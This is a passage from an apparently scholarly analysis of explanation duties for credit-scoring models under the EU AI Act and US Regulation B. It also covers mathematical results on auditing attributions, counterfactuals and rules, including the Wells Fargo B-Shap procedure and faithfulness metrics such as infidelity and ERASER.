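The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs. The developer must also supply instructions that cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining those outputs.

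Whether Article 13 covers the explanation tool probably depends on where the tool came from. If a bank buys a scoring model with a built-in tool for generating reasons, the tool is part of the system and the instructions should describe it. If the bank later adds SHAP software from another supplier, the model's developer has no obvious duty to document that software. Even in the first case, the instructions could describe what the tool can do without reporting how often its explanations are right.

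Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces Article 86, which applies to the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer in the act. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Since the decision only has to be based on the system's output, the right should also cover a refusal that a bank employee signs after reading the score.

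This right covers the explanation but not information about the mechanism that generated it, so a bank could use LIME, SHAP or an employee's summary without naming the method or its settings. Article 86 also lacks the phrase "actually applied". A court might well require accuracy, since a false explanation is hardly meaningful, but it would have to find its own way to measure it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice gave the GDPR right the same purpose.

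Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed on 8 July, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Those sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and most of the duties of developers and deployers. The amending law set no new date for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* also treats the general date as unchanged. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that predates the amendments, gives 2 August 2026 specifically for Article 86.

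A bank could still argue that the right does not bind it yet. It could say, for example, that the rule classifying systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so no credit model counts as high-risk before December 2027. This argument seems fairly weak, because Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists.

A stronger argument relies on Article 111. As amended, it applies the act to operators of high-risk systems already in service before Chapter III's starting date only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would exempt a scoring model in use today from Article 86 until the bank redesigned it, possibly for many years. For now, an applicant whom an automated system refuses can rely more safely on the GDPR.

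### Principal reasons in the United States

In the US, a creditor that refuses credit or makes certain unfavourable changes to an existing account must state its "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices as a case study of what a faithful explanation has to get right.

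The official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For a credit scoring system, the notice may mention only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of credit history" can be enough, without saying how long the history was or how long it needed to be. An auditor can't test such a reason as directly as the variation in data that the EU court suggested, because the reason doesn't indicate what would happen if the history were a year longer.

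The rule about scored factors matters for lenders that use Shapley values, because SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, can give a share of the score to a postcode that the model never uses. The postcode could then appear in the notice as a principal reason. Replacing features one group at a time with the values of a fixed reference profile avoids this problem, since changing an unused feature doesn't affect the score.

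The official commentary allows more than one method for choosing the reasons. Its two examples compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One example uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A bank could follow the commentary with either average, but the two can produce different reasons, just as the choice of reference profile changed the main reason for the applicant with an income of 40.

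Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the duty. The first is to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. This works only if the reasons are faithful, because otherwise a creditor could refuse someone over a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason. The second is to help applicants learn where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct a mistake in their records.

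In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, clarified in a circular that creditors must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In 2025 it withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023 as part of a broader withdrawal of guidance. This removed an explicit statement about algorithms, but the duty still applies because the law and the official commentary did not change.

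Then, on 22 April 2026, the bureau published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. The test allowed challenges to lending practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's summary lists amendments on disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, but none on the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that this duty remains in place, as does the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

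The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law.

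The change limits how accurate explanations can be used. Suppose a model penalises short credit histories, and recent immigrants are refused far more often as a result. A notice that gives "length of credit history" as the reason for refusal is accurate. Before the change, someone could have combined many such notices with data on who received them to argue that the practice had a discriminatory effect. Regulation B no longer supports that argument.

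### The Wells Fargo procedure

Finding the largest shortfall is simple on a points scorecard, which gives each factor its own points, but a neural network has no such points. Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models like this, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The application does not establish that the bank sends notices produced this way, but Shanklin and colleagues chose the procedure because it came from industry. Other proposals, including ones from the companies Upstart, Fiddler and H2O.ai, give less detail about how they work.

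The procedure starts from a model that predicts the probability $p$ that an applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone whose probability is above a threshold. The calculations use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise with the probability, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The bank then takes four steps:

1. It groups related inputs into factors that it could name in a letter. For example, several measures of past borrowing become "credit history".
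2. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and the profile's score among the factors, using a form of the Shapley value called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. Starting from the profile, it switches the factors to the applicant's values one by one, records how much each switch raises the score, and averages over all possible orders.
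4. It names the factors with the largest contributions, up to a fixed number of reasons.

Problems arise when two factors matter only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four weaknesses: a short credit history, high utilisation (using much of her available credit), a past delinquency (a late or missed payment) and several recent lender inquiries. The short history and high utilisation together add 4 to her score, but only when both are present. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

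B-Shap gives the delinquency 3 and the inquiries 2.5. History and utilisation get 2 each, because each adds nothing if the bank switches it before the other and 4 if the bank switches it afterwards, and B-Shap takes the average. A notice with two reasons will therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries.

But if the applicant could correct only one thing, she should choose history or utilisation. Correcting either would break the combination and lower her score by 4, compared with 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. If approval required a drop of 3.5, lower utilisation alone would get her the loan, but correcting just one of the two reasons in the letter would not. And if the bank had the wrong figure for her utilisation, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

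Ranking factors by what each correction achieves alone would not always work for the bank. Shanklin and colleagues point to the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Suppose history and utilisation together still add 4, but either one is now enough to trigger the full amount. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would give both factors zero, even though they account for the largest single penalty.

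B-Shap gives history and utilisation 2 each in this case as well, since whichever factor the bank switches first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. The attributions and the notice are identical to those in the original example, but the right advice differs, because in one case the applicant can fix either factor and in the other she has to fix both. An auditor can find out which case applies with three queries to the model, replacing history alone, utilisation alone and then both.

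### A test that always agrees with the procedure

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the bank's ranking is equivalent to a test of faithfulness. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the profile's values and records how far the score falls each time. It also records what fraction of the factors named in the notice were in the group. The notice's mark is the correlation between these two numbers. With $m$ factors in total, a group $D$ of $|D|$ factors gets a weight proportional to

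$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors there are 14 possible groups, leaving out the empty group and the full set. Each group of one or three factors gets a weight of 1/11, and each group of two gets 1/22. Applied to the original example, the test gives these marks to the possible two-reason notices:

| Factors in the notice | Average B-Shap contribution | Mark in the test | Fall in score if she corrects both |
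|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation (or history) | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Inquiries and utilisation (or history) | 2.25 | 0.51 | 6.5 |
| History and utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The bank's notice necessarily gets the highest mark because the test ranks notices in the same order as the procedure. An auditor using this test would therefore confirm every notice the bank had calculated correctly. That would be a useful check on the bank's arithmetic, but it would not be evidence that the bank had disclosed the right reasons.

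The last column also complicates the case against the bank. An applicant who can correct two things gains most by correcting the delinquency and either utilisation or history. History and utilisation are the two best single corrections, but they make the worst pair because the second adds nothing to the first. To make its notices as helpful as possible, a lender would have to decide how many corrections it expects an applicant to make.

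A reasonable argument for dividing joint effects as B-Shap does is that it avoids double counting. If history and utilisation each received the full 4, the contributions would sum to 13.5, although the gap between the applicant and the profile is only 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues accept this advantage but object that it justifies the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and the commentary doesn't define the term that way. A notice names factors without giving their shares. The educational purpose supports naming the factors whose correction would matter most, but as the either-or penalty shows, it doesn't provide a complete rule for choosing them. Shanklin and colleagues leave the conflict unresolved and ask a lender that uses the ranking to justify it.

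Their analysis is conceptual, so finding out how often interactions change the reasons in real notices would require tests on actual credit models. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the US research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, reports tests of tools for generating notices, but Shanklin and colleagues note that those tests used different criteria for assessing the reasons. A tool could therefore do well in them without handling joint effects in a way that suits applicants.

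### Choosing the profile and the factors

Shanklin and colleagues find a clearer answer for the reference profile than for the other choices. They argue for a profile tied to the standard for approval, preferably one close to the threshold. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it should compare her with someone the bank would approve. The first of the commentary's two examples also uses applicants at or just above the passing mark. And an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how she falls short, which a comparison with an outstanding borrower may not tell her.

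Nair and colleagues discuss several profiles, including the point on the approval threshold closest to the applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. Such a profile can produce reasons that have little to do with approval.

Suppose the favourable profile in the four-factor example has no recent inquiries, while a typical applicant who just qualifies has as many as the woman the bank refused. Her inquiries contribute 2.5 and appear in the notice if the bank compares her with the favourable profile, but they contribute nothing if it compares her with the borderline one. If the two profiles are otherwise the same, the delinquency still ranks first with 3, and history and utilisation tie for second with 2 each. One of them would then enter the notice, depending on how the bank breaks ties.

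Comparing the applicant with a closer profile could change the result even more. If her score must fall by 3.5 for approval, one approved profile is identical to hers except for low utilisation. B-Shap then assigns utilisation the entire gap of 4, and the notice names it first. But a profile that differs only in credit history would also qualify, and it would make history the sole reason. Which profile is "closest" depends on how the bank measures distance, the same choice that determined the advice to the law students in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

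The way the bank groups its inputs also affects which reasons it gives. If it combined history and utilisation into one factor called "use of credit", that factor would contribute 4 and rank first, followed by the delinquency. The joint effect would no longer be split, and correcting both named factors would lower the score by 7, the most for any pair in the table. But the reason would be vaguer, because the applicant couldn't tell from "use of credit" whether to pay down her balance or wait for her history to lengthen. She also couldn't learn from the notice how the bank made any of these choices, because a creditor need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant.

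## Mathematical results on what inputs and outputs can prove

Credit law in the EU and the US requires accurate reasons but sets no measure of accuracy. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) proposes two properties that an auditor could measure. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if the method can explain the model's output on any input. The paper defines at least one metric for each property and for each of three forms of explanation: attributions, counterfactuals and rules. The table gives one simple way to measure each.

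| Form | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Average gap between the stated contributions and the auditor's own measurement of the same quantity | Share of inputs on which that gap stays below an agreed limit |
| Counterfactual | Share of the stated changes that flip the output when the auditor runs them | Share of inputs for which the mechanism finds a change that flips the output |
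| Rule | Share of the inputs fitting the rule that get the stated output | Share of inputs that fit at least one of the mechanism's rules |

For a single rule, these quantities are usually called precision and coverage. Suppose the bank's rule is "income below £45,000 means refusal". If 400 of 1,000 applicants earn less than that and the model refuses 380 of those 400, the rule has a precision of 95% and a coverage of 40%.

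"Completeness" has other meanings in other work. Sokol and Flach use it to mean how well an explanation carries over to similar cases, and much of the attribution literature uses it to mean that contributions add up to the output. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, used it to mean describing the whole model, and found metrics for the soundness of attributions but none for their completeness.

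An explanation can be perfectly sound and available for every input without being worth having, as with "The model refused you because its output was a refusal." *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of tautology to show that a faithful explanation can be useless. To be useful, an explanation has to make some claim about other inputs, and an auditor needs other inputs to check that claim.

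### One explanation, seen by one person

CK, the Austrian woman in the phone contract case, at first had one score and one explanation of it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, proved that someone in that position cannot tell a true explanation from an invented one. They compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and invents another reason. In their set-up, the model runs on the provider's server, and the applicant doesn't trust the provider. The provider can legitimately use some features but wants to hide its use of others, such as age or sex. The applicant can check only that the stated reasons are true of her and fit the decision.

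Those checks are too weak because, for any one decision, half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only legitimate features would have decided the same way. An explanation that fits one of those models passes both checks, whatever features the real model used. The theorem covers only a single request to a provider that is free to invent its explanations, made by an applicant without further evidence such as other people's decisions or a cryptographic proof that the explanation came from the real model.

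If two applicants match on every legitimate feature but get different outcomes, comparing their decisions shows that the model used a hidden feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call the two an incoherent pair and prove that every model that relies on hidden features has at least one. An auditor could find a pair by trying every possible input, but a realistic number of features makes that infeasible, and a partial search that finds no pair doesn't prove that none exists.

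To see how rare such pairs are, they trained 30 neural networks on data from 1,000 German bank customers and swapped sensitive features between real profiles. Swapping employment, age, foreigner status, and sex and marital status together changed 4.25% of decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that to be 99% confident of finding such a pair, an auditor would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. A simple calculation from the average rates gives lower numbers, 107 and about 1,700. They present this as evidence that detection is hard, which is fair for an individual applicant, especially if the provider limits queries, but a regulator with automated access could easily test 2,555 pairs.

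What a pair proves also depends on whether the stated reasons are meant to be sufficient, meaning that everyone to whom they apply gets the same decision. Le Merrer and Trédan assume they are. A US notice that gives "length of credit history" as a reason doesn't imply that it is sufficient. An incoherent pair would still prove that the lender's model uses a hidden feature, but it wouldn't prove that the stated reason was false.

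### An audit with random inputs

Applicants could pool their letters, or a regulator could collect them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters an auditor would need. They treat the explanation for an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ inside that region. The bank's region might be "income between 25 and 45, history under four years", and its rule might be "refuse everyone here". LIME and gradient explanations approximately fit this description, since they use a linear rule and leave the region implicit. The results below don't cover SHAP, because it is unclear which region a Shapley value describes.

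The auditor sees $n$ inputs from the population, picked at random, with the model's output and the explanation for each, and cannot ask about any others. The error of one explanation is the share of its region on which the rule and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses an error $\gamma$ at which an explanation becomes unacceptable, say 10%, and tries to estimate the share of people who get unacceptable explanations:

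$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \geq \gamma\bigr]$$

Measuring $L(x)$ takes other inputs that happen to fall inside $R_x$. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. The theorem is that for every auditing procedure, some model and some explanation mechanism with regions of this size will defeat it. The auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third whenever

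$$n \leq \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ is the larger of $\varepsilon_1$, the tolerance the auditor allows in the threshold $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon_2$, the tolerance in the estimated share. For small tolerances, the number of inputs needed grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

Regions shrink quickly as they restrict more features. Suppose a model has ten features, inputs are spread evenly over the range of each, and a region covers half of every range. A random input falls inside the region with a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the auditor needs about 100,000 inputs to place 100 inside it. With 20 features, the auditor would need more than 100 million. But a rule that restricts only two features covers a quarter of all inputs, so 400 inputs are enough. Short rules can therefore be practical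 to audit even if the model has many features. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so the region around a typical applicant will hold more people than this calculation suggests, and the region around an unusual applicant will hold fewer.

In the worst case, an auditor cannot make up for having too few inputs in each region by averaging rough estimates over many regions. The proof constructs models for which too few inputs per region give no information about whether the share of bad explanations is about a half or slightly higher, and an estimate within the auditor's tolerances must distinguish the two.

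The theorem requires, roughly speaking, that at least one feature vary continuously, so that the population is not concentrated on a few exact values. The threshold $\gamma$ must be below 1/3 and both tolerances below 1/48. The proof also requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $\varepsilon_2^2$, which puts it below 1 in 2,304. The ten-feature region is too large to meet this condition. The example's arithmetic is still right, but the theorem only starts to apply at around twelve features, where the region holds 1 input in 4,096.

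Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a procedure that works if the regions are large enough. It splits the inputs into two batches and uses one batch to test the explanations for the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

inputs, so the size of the regions largely decides whether the audit is feasible.

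For some models, an explanation can be accurate only if it covers a tiny region of inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct such a model, with inputs on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions and the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of the region it covers or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the inputs, which is 1 in 19,683 for ten dimensions. They expect explanations of image models to be just as local, because a heat map for one photograph is unlikely to predict the model's output on another. This is plausible, but they support it with published examples rather than measurements.

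They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never audit explanations. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns small regions and the worst case, and they accept that rules can be auditable on tables with few features. Estimating how many explanations are bad is also harder than catching a single false one. If the bank's rule is to refuse everyone in a region without exception, one approved applicant there refutes it.

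### When the auditor can choose the inputs

An auditor who can query the model freely has no shortage of inputs. The auditor can make up 100 inputs that lie inside a region and run them, rather than wait for 100 random inputs to fall there. If the rule fails on ten of them, its true error is probably between about 5% and 18%. That is precise enough to detect a badly wrong explanation, and the test needs 100 queries whether there are 20 features or 200.

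The advantage of random inputs is that the same batch can test every explanation. In the ten-feature example, 100,000 random inputs are enough to test thousands of explanations, while chosen inputs take 100 queries for each one. Chosen inputs therefore need fewer queries only for up to about 1,000 explanations. With 20 features, that limit rises to about a million.

An auditor who chooses the inputs needs some cooperation from the bank. The bank has to disclose the region that each explanation covers, which LIME's output doesn't include, and answer test queries with the model it uses for real applicants. The auditor also needs to know the population well enough to construct realistic inputs, because $L(x)$ weights errors by how common the inputs are.

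*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how much explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to check a property of a model, such as whether postcode ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in postcode. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

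For a linear model, a single query for the closest counterfactual answers the question. Suppose the bank from earlier approves anyone whose score, income plus three times the years of history, is at least 56. An applicant with an income of 40 and two years of history scores 46. The closest approved input, measured by straight-line distance, has an income of 41 and five years of history. The changes, 1 and 3, match the weights in the formula because the shortest route to a straight boundary always runs in the direction of the weights. So if the counterfactual leaves postcode unchanged, the model ignores postcode.

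Rules are less useful. In the worst case they provide no information beyond the model's outputs, although typical rules saved many queries in experiments by Yadav and colleagues.

These results assume that the provider answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the type of model, so they apply to using explanations, not checking them. If the bank made up the counterfactual, the single-query audit would give a wrong answer about postcode. The auditor can confirm with one query that the bank would approve an income of 41 and five years of history, but confirming that the bank would reject every closer input takes many more queries.

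### What an attribution leaves open

People often read an attribution as a prediction. If income contributed +10, then presumably more income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large family of methods this inference can be no better than guessing. The family consists of methods with two properties:

- The contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference.
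- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem covers questions about what happens to the output when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value. These include whether increasing a feature would help the applicant and whether a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, matters at all.

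An example with a single feature shows why the inference fails. The table gives two models' scores at different incomes, in thousands of pounds. Between the listed incomes, each model's score changes linearly.

| Income | 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Score from model B | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 20 |

The applicant earns 30, and the reference consists of two people who earn 10 and 50. Both models give the applicant a score of 50 and the reference an average of 40. Income is the only feature, so it contributes the whole difference of +10 in both models. But a pay rise would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B. The contribution can also change when scores for incomes close to hers stay the same. If model A gave a score of 100 to someone earning 50, the reference average would be 60 and her income would contribute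 −10.

All three attributions are correct. They compare the applicant with the reference, and that comparison depends on scores far from hers, while the effect of a pay rise depends on scores close to hers.

The theorem treats the inference as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls". The sensitivity of the test is its guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is true, and the specificity is its guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is true. For any test that uses only the attribution,

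$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so it does as well as any test allowed by this bound.

The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that the reference includes values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine either behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and attributions give the right answer for them. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible model, so it doesn't rule out that attributions point the right way for most models people actually train.

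Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They trained ten networks on each, moved features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing. The problem therefore occurs outside contrived models, though eight data sets can't establish how often it arises in credit scoring.

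An auditor with a specific question can escape the theorem by putting the question to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, the auditor tries $n$ random values of it within a distance $\delta$ and sees whether any of them moves the output. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and that a feature counts as important if it can move the output by $\varepsilon$. This test never flags a feature that has no effect, and it detects an important one with a probability of at least

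$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP when $L$ is known, because it also holds for models that can't change abruptly.

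### What the recipient needs to know about the model

The same difficulty affects other kinds of explanation. Günther and colleagues start with the models the recipient considers possible and keep only those that give the output she received. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs that those models could otherwise produce on a random sample of other inputs. Whether it does depends on what she already knows about the model.

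| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | Functions whose gradient is limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Rule without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
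| The closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The results for SHAP apply to its interventional version, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. They all concern tabular data, not text or images.

A counterfactual reveals more about a model when it is guaranteed to be the closest one. If the bank tells the applicant only that she would be approved with an income of 41 and five years of history, she learns about one input. A complicated model might still refuse someone with an income of 42 and the same history. If the bank guarantees that this is the closest approved input, she also learns that the model refuses everyone less than about 3.2 units away from her, the straight-line distance for changes of 1 and 3. An auditor can test that claim. In practice, software searches for counterfactuals by trial and error, so it can't guarantee that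 it has found the closest one.

Collecting more explanations of an uninformative kind never helps. A sufficiently complicated model can satisfy each one by adjusting its behaviour on a tiny part of the input space and do anything elsewhere. This standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what many explanations might make probable, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

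The proposed remedy is for providers to disclose information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. For example, a bank could state the depth of its decision tree, or a limit on how much the score can change per £1,000 of income. Either disclosure would give an auditor a specific claim to test, but neither is on the seven-item disclosure list.

Retraining causes a separate problem for rankings of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and rank every pair of features. Suppose that applicants' incomes and savings always rise and fall together. One version of the bank's model might rely on income and the next on savings, with identical accuracy. A ranking that stays the same for both versions has to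 be wrong about at least one of them. The bank could avoid this by declaring a tie, but then it would not have ranked every pair. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on the features differently. If an applicant's main reason changes from income to savings after the bank retrains its model, both letters may be correct, and the auditor has to test each one against the version that produced it.

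## Tests that change the input and watch the output

An auditor who can query the model can test an explanation by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. For example, the bank with the linear score might tell an applicant that having two years of credit history instead of six lowered her score by 12 points. The auditor changes her history to six years, leaves everything else the same and checks whether her score rises by 12 points.

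Running the model is easier for the auditor than deciding what the explanation implies, which changes to try and how to turn the results into a verdict. Researchers have made these decisions in many ways. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of automatic tests for explanations of all kinds, sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which ones to use.

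### Predicting the size of a change

An attribution gives numbers, so an auditor can test whether they predict how far the output moves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure of this called infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the explained input, $f$ is the model and $I$ is a random change that the auditor subtracts from the input. The explanation $\phi$ has one weight per feature. Multiplying each feature's change by its weight and summing gives the predicted change in the output, $I^{\top}\phi$. The term in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so zero is a perfect score.

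The weights have to be per unit of each feature. A SHAP contribution is the total for a feature's whole change from the reference profile, so an auditor who uses contributions as weights in the formula can fail a correct explanation. This problem doesn't arise when every feature is either present or absent, as in the earlier example where features A and B had Shapley values of 15 and 25. Another explanation might give 20 and 30, which is how much the score falls when the auditor deletes A or B alone from the full input.

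| Deleted | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| A and B | 40 | 40 | 50 |

If the auditor deletes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 25 and the rival explanation has zero. If the auditor always deletes both features, the Shapley values have zero and the rival has 100. If the auditor uses all three deletions equally often, the Shapley values have about 17 and the rival has about 33.

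Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Gradients have the lowest possible infidelity for tiny changes to one feature. When features are deleted one at a time, the best explanation is the list of how much each deletion changes the output. When random groups are deleted with a certain weighting, it is the Shapley values. The auditor's choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which explanation scores best. Yeh and colleagues consider this freedom useful, because the perturbations should be the ones that matter for the purpose. For images, for example, they delete whole squares, because deleting scattered pixels removes little information when the neighbouring pixels remain.

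### Keeping and deleting the selected features

Many explanations only name features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for these, along with seven text data sets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. If $f$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer and $R$ is the set of selected features, the measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

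$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R)$$

Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the answer drops when the auditor keeps only the selected features. A low number is good, which is confusing given the name. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the auditor deletes those features and keeps the rest, and a high number is good.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Suppose an applicant has a recent bankruptcy and an unpaid court judgment. The model's probability of refusal is 0.9 if either or both are present and 0.1 if neither is. If the bank's letter names only the bankruptcy, its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is a perfect score. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but that is the worst possible score here, because the court judgment keeps the probability at 0.9 after the auditor deletes the bankruptcy.

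Now suppose the model refuses only applicants who have both problems. The same letter then gets 0.8 on both measures, which is the worst score for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness. All of these numbers are correct. In the original case, the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, but the refusal didn't depend on it.

Naming both problems gives the best result on both measures with either model. But so does naming every item on the application form, because keeping every item loses no evidence and deleting every item removes all of it. The measures are therefore informative only if the auditor limits the length of the explanation. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues did this by testing the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results.

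In their results, the two measures sometimes disagreed about which method was better. They compared gradients with attention weights, which are numbers inside some networks that control how much each word feeds into the next step. On five of the seven data sets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. But the sufficiency scores differed by at most 0.015 on those five, and LIME beat both methods on both measures on six of the seven. In these experiments, the measures mostly disagreed about methods that performed similarly.

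Attention weights also matched the human annotations best on five data sets, yet they had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. An auditor who favored explanations that highlighted sensible words would often have chosen the method whose words had the least effect on the model's output.

### What the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first. The model's score is 20 with four features present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are calculated using each explanation's two highest-weighted features.

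| Weights for A, B, C and D | Selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
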